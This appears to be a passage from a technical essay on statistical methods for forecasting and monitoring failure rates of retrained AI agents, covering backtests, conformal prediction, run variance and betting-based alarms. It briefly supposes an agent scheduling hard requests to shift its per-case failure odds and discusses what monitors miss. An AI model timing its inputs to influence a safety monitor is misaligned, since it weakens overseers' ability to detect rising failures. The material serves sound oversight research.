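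The choice of score can reverse a result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared algorithms that learn each of 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play. CURL seemed better than an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's developers had reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end. When DER was scored the same way, its scores were far higher than those published for CURL.

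A definition can only include conditions that somebody thought of. Before the attack on KataGo, a forecaster would probably not have listed "no opponent builds ring-shaped traps" as a condition.

### Backtest on earlier training

In a backtest, the forecaster hides the later part of a finished training run, fits a method to the earlier part and compares its predictions with what happened. The hidden part should be as long relative to the earlier part as the real forecast period is relative to the data available. To forecast week 40 from the first 20 weeks, the forecaster should test whether the method can predict week 20 from the first 10, which is much harder than predicting it from the first 19.

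The forecaster should choose the curve before looking at the hidden part, because curves that fit early training equally well can diverge later, as they did for language models. The forecaster should also compare the method with a forecast of no change, which was hard to beat for GPT-5.4.

Forecasters need to record the forecast error for each behaviour separately. Suppose a method predicts the rates of ten kinds of mistake and gets nine exactly right. For the tenth, it predicts 0.1% and the actual rate is 2%. The average forecast error is only 0.19 percentage points, but the tenth mistake is 20 times as common as predicted.

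van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a useful set of runs for backtesting. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, performance dropped at every size except the largest. A rising curve fitted to the first 10,000 steps would have missed the drop, and a backtest on the small models would have exposed the mistake. But a forecaster who then expected a drop in the largest models would have been wrong as well.

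Predictions for the same run are not independent tests. If the run collapses in week 30, the predictions for all later weeks fail together. A backtest also can't assess forecasts of a behaviour that occurred in none of the runs.

### Count comparable training runs

Independent runs of the same training recipe are exchangeable, even though each agent produces its own data. Conformal prediction therefore works across runs even when it fails within a single run. Suppose the company trains its agent n times in a simulator and records each agent's error rate after 40 weeks. The next run is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs, so its chance of having the highest error rate is 1/(n + 1). A finite upper limit that holds with 95% probability therefore requires at least 19 earlier runs.

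That 95% is an average over all the sets of earlier runs the company might have drawn, and the figure for the set it did draw may be lower. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, 48% of calibration sets give intervals that miss more than 10% of new cases. With 19 runs, the chance that more than 5% of future runs would be worse than the worst so far is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 runs.

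If a developer adds runs one by one and recalculates the limit each time, each recalculation is another chance for the limit to be wrong. Hultberg and colleagues add a safety margin that, with a chosen probability, keeps the limit valid at every sample size at once. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, but by their formula the limit at these levels is not finite until run 138.

If each run either fails or doesn't, and none of n runs has failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. The table lists how many runs different claims require.

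| Claim | Earlier runs needed |
|---|---|
| The next run has a 95% chance of being no worse than the worst so far | 19 |
| The next run has a 95% chance of falling between the best and the worst so far | 39 |
| With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs will be worse than the worst so far | 59 |
| With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs will exceed the limit, however often the developer recalculates it | 138 |
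| With 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs fail, given that none has failed so far | 299 |

Researchers rarely have this many runs. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 3 to 10 are usual in reinforcement learning, because even five runs on each of some 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 GPU-days. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times and found that estimating an algorithm's median score across games takes about 50 to 100 runs. With three runs, the confidence intervals they tested were too narrow. They recommend averaging the middle half of the scores, which varies less from sample to sample. This average works well for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor basis for forecasting failures because it discards the worst quarter of the results. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution, which keeps the failures visible.

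The shape of that distribution matters as much as the number of runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and many were lopsided or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, with scores more than one standard deviation from the mean.

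Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560, with a 95% confidence interval of about 488 to 632, and no run scored within that interval. More runs would narrow the interval, but 30% of runs would still fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would include the failures here but miss a failure that affects one run in 50.

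### When a large system gets only one training run

Nobody trains a frontier language model 59 times, but repeated runs of smaller models can partly replace those runs. In the PolyPythias runs, average accuracy varied little between runs of the same size, so one run's average score is a fair guide to another's. Individual answers were much less consistent, with agreement between runs of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally popular answers, this means that two models pick the same answer about 63% of the time, even if their overall scores are identical.

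Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss, and both were among the ten largest models. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would fall in that group only about 4% of the time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the problem becomes more common as models get larger. Looking only at the 40 smaller runs would not have revealed it.

Repeated training runs can also explain apparent jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last layers and retrained it on different mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times per mix. When questions made up 10% of the data, the scores formed two clusters. Models in one cluster scored close to 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Models in the other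 scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or more.

The chance that a training run succeeds can rise gradually with model size, so a forecaster who trains one model per size might see a small model fail and a larger one succeed, and wrongly infer that the ability requires the larger size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. In their experiments on addition, which used hundreds of runs per size, both quantities mostly rose smoothly, although success was impossible below a minimum size.

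Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute, and this stage alone can cause large differences between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same data. Fine-tuning always made the models more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report, so an error bar that covers both sources is about 1.7 times as wide as the usual one.

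*Why2Speak* (2026) compares how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning under two reward schemes, using three reinforcement-learning runs for each. Rewarding accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and rewarding faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each effect was statistically significant within its run, but runs of the same scheme differed more than the two schemes did. A developer who had seen only the second accuracy run would have forecast the wrong sign for the third.

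Repeating the last stage leaves out variation from the initial training, so the developer still has little direct evidence about what another full run would produce.

### Vary what is deployed

Records from one deployed model can't show whether the model is causing a shift, because the world may have changed anyway. The developer has to deploy different models or predictions and compare what follows. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method called CheckerBoard:

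1. Divide a feature, such as income, into bands. Predict "yes" for every case in alternate bands and "no" in the others, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, swap the two.
2. In each period, compare the first cases with the last ones to measure which kinds of case became more common. Do this separately for correct and incorrect predictions.
3. Test whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions. If they do, the predictions are probably influencing the data.

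A shift from outside is unlikely to follow the pattern, because the pattern keeps swapping. In simulations, the method usually detected strong feedback but missed weak feedback, and sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came faster than the swaps. But in data without feedback, it falsely detected feedback in up to 20% of trials. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but their test used a significance level of 1%, so a developer should measure the false-detection rate instead of relying on the p-value.

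They also tried two ordinary drift detectors. One monitors a model's errors and found nothing, because the feedback didn't make the model less accurate. The other monitors the inputs. It detected most feedback and outperformed CheckerBoard when the deployed model caused the shift, but it can't distinguish feedback from a shift that would have happened anyway.

CheckerBoard requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable for loans or medical diagnoses. It failed on a fraud dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were positive, and nobody has tested it on real feedback because no suitable dataset exists. It also works only until the deployed model reaches a stable state, because the data then stop changing. Feedback can still be present then, and the next model may cause a new shift.

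A gentler test randomly assigns people to one of two reasonable models and compares the outcomes of similar people. Similar models cause similar outcomes, so the test can need a large sample to detect a difference. For the coin whose bias depends on the forecast, the starting model and the first retrained one lead to 70% and 74% heads. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 2,000 tosses per model. The first and second retrained models lead to 74% and 74.8% heads, and detecting that difference takes about 47,000 tosses per model. Randomising by person also misses effects that spread between the groups, such as applicants telling one another how to improve a score.

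### Recalibrate as outcomes arrive

If the data keep shifting, the forecaster can adjust the intervals after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal prediction but let its miss level vary. Let α be the target share of misses and α_t the level that the method uses in round t. After each round,

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

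where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The method keeps the share of misses close to the target because the level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the interval includes every possible outcome, so the next round can't be a miss and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next round must be a miss. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total movement equals γ times the accumulated gap between target and actual misses, so after T rounds

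|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α_1 = 0.1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so the share of misses is between 8.2% and 11.8%. The proof requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so it also covers data that react to the forecasts.

However, the guarantee tightens slowly. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.18, and a company that issues one forecast a day would need 27 years to reach 10,000 rounds. A larger step tightens the bound faster but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below 0, and the next interval includes every possible value.

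Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. They show four stocks for which fixed conformal intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed within the range expected from chance, and they also did well on the other stocks.

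*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream. Like the online calibration methods described earlier, it guarantees nothing about any single round. All 1,000 misses in 10,000 refund forecasts could concern the same vulnerable group of customers. The method also requires each outcome to be known soon after the forecast, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. It changes only the interval, so if an agent is getting worse, the intervals will keep widening while the agent continues to get worse.

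### Monitor with a test that allows constant checking

The company also needs to know when its claim of a 1% failure rate has become false. An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester decides in advance when to look, so repeating it every day adds a new chance of a false alarm each time. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that remains valid however often people look and whenever they stop.

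The test works like a gambler's wealth in a series of bets against the claim. It starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, ε is the claimed maximum failure rate and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 4, a failure multiplies the score by 4.96 and a success by 0.96. If failures have a probability of 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. Under that condition, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the agent's entire life.

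The alarm goes off if two of the first 7 cases are failures, or three of the first 47. At a true failure rate of 5%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.041 per case on average, so the score takes roughly 73 cases to reach 20.

The cases don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. The agent may retrain and choose its own inputs, provided that the next case's probability of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1%. This is stricter than requiring an average failure rate of 1%. Suppose the agent never fails at easy requests, fails at 10% of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. If hard requests arrive at random, each new case has a 1% chance of failure and the guarantee holds. If the agent saves the hard requests for Friday, each case that day has a 10% chance of failure, and the alarm may go off even though the weekly average is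 1%.

The size of the bet determines which violations the test can detect. With λ = 4, the score tends to shrink unless the failure rate is above about 2.5%, so a rise from 1% to 2% may never cause an alarm. With λ = 1, the test would detect that rise after about 770 cases. Timans and colleagues adjust the bet to the failures seen so far instead of fixing it in advance. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on past data.

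A long run of successes makes a later rise in failures slower to detect. After 100 successes in a row, the score with λ = 4 is only 0.017, and if the failure rate then jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about 171 cases instead of 73. The company could restart the score every Sunday, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm, or up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average.

Timans and colleagues monitored an image classifier that was shown more and more unfamiliar pictures, a classifier of satellite images taken over several years, and a model of a ship's engine as it wore out. In the first two, an alarm based on the running average of errors reacted sooner but gave too many false alarms. The betting score kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to react, though it was faster than other methods with the same guarantee.

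Even if the alarm hasn't gone off, the agent may be failing more often than claimed, because the increase may be too small or too recent for the test to detect. The test also counts only the failures that somebody notices. If customers stop appealing against wrong refusals, the score will fall even if the agent is getting worse.

### The first severe failure

Recalibration and monitoring rely on observed failures, so neither can prevent the first one. For a claim that severe failures occur at most once in 10,000 cases, a bet of λ = 100 would trigger the alarm after a single failure if it came within the first 162 cases. If the harm from that failure is irreversible, the alarm can only prevent a repetition.

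By the rule of 3/n, testing beforehand would require about 30,000 cases without a severe failure to support the same claim, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the agent handles 5,000 requests a week and retrains every Sunday, no version handles that many. Pooling cases across versions is justified only if retraining doesn't raise the risk, which is what the company wants to find out.

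Early warning signs help where they exist. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose before training collapsed, but the Go program KataGo often showed no sign of trouble until a move before it lost its stones. A company can also limit harm by releasing each version to a few customers first. However, if one case in 10,000 ends in a severe failure, a trial of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of showing none.
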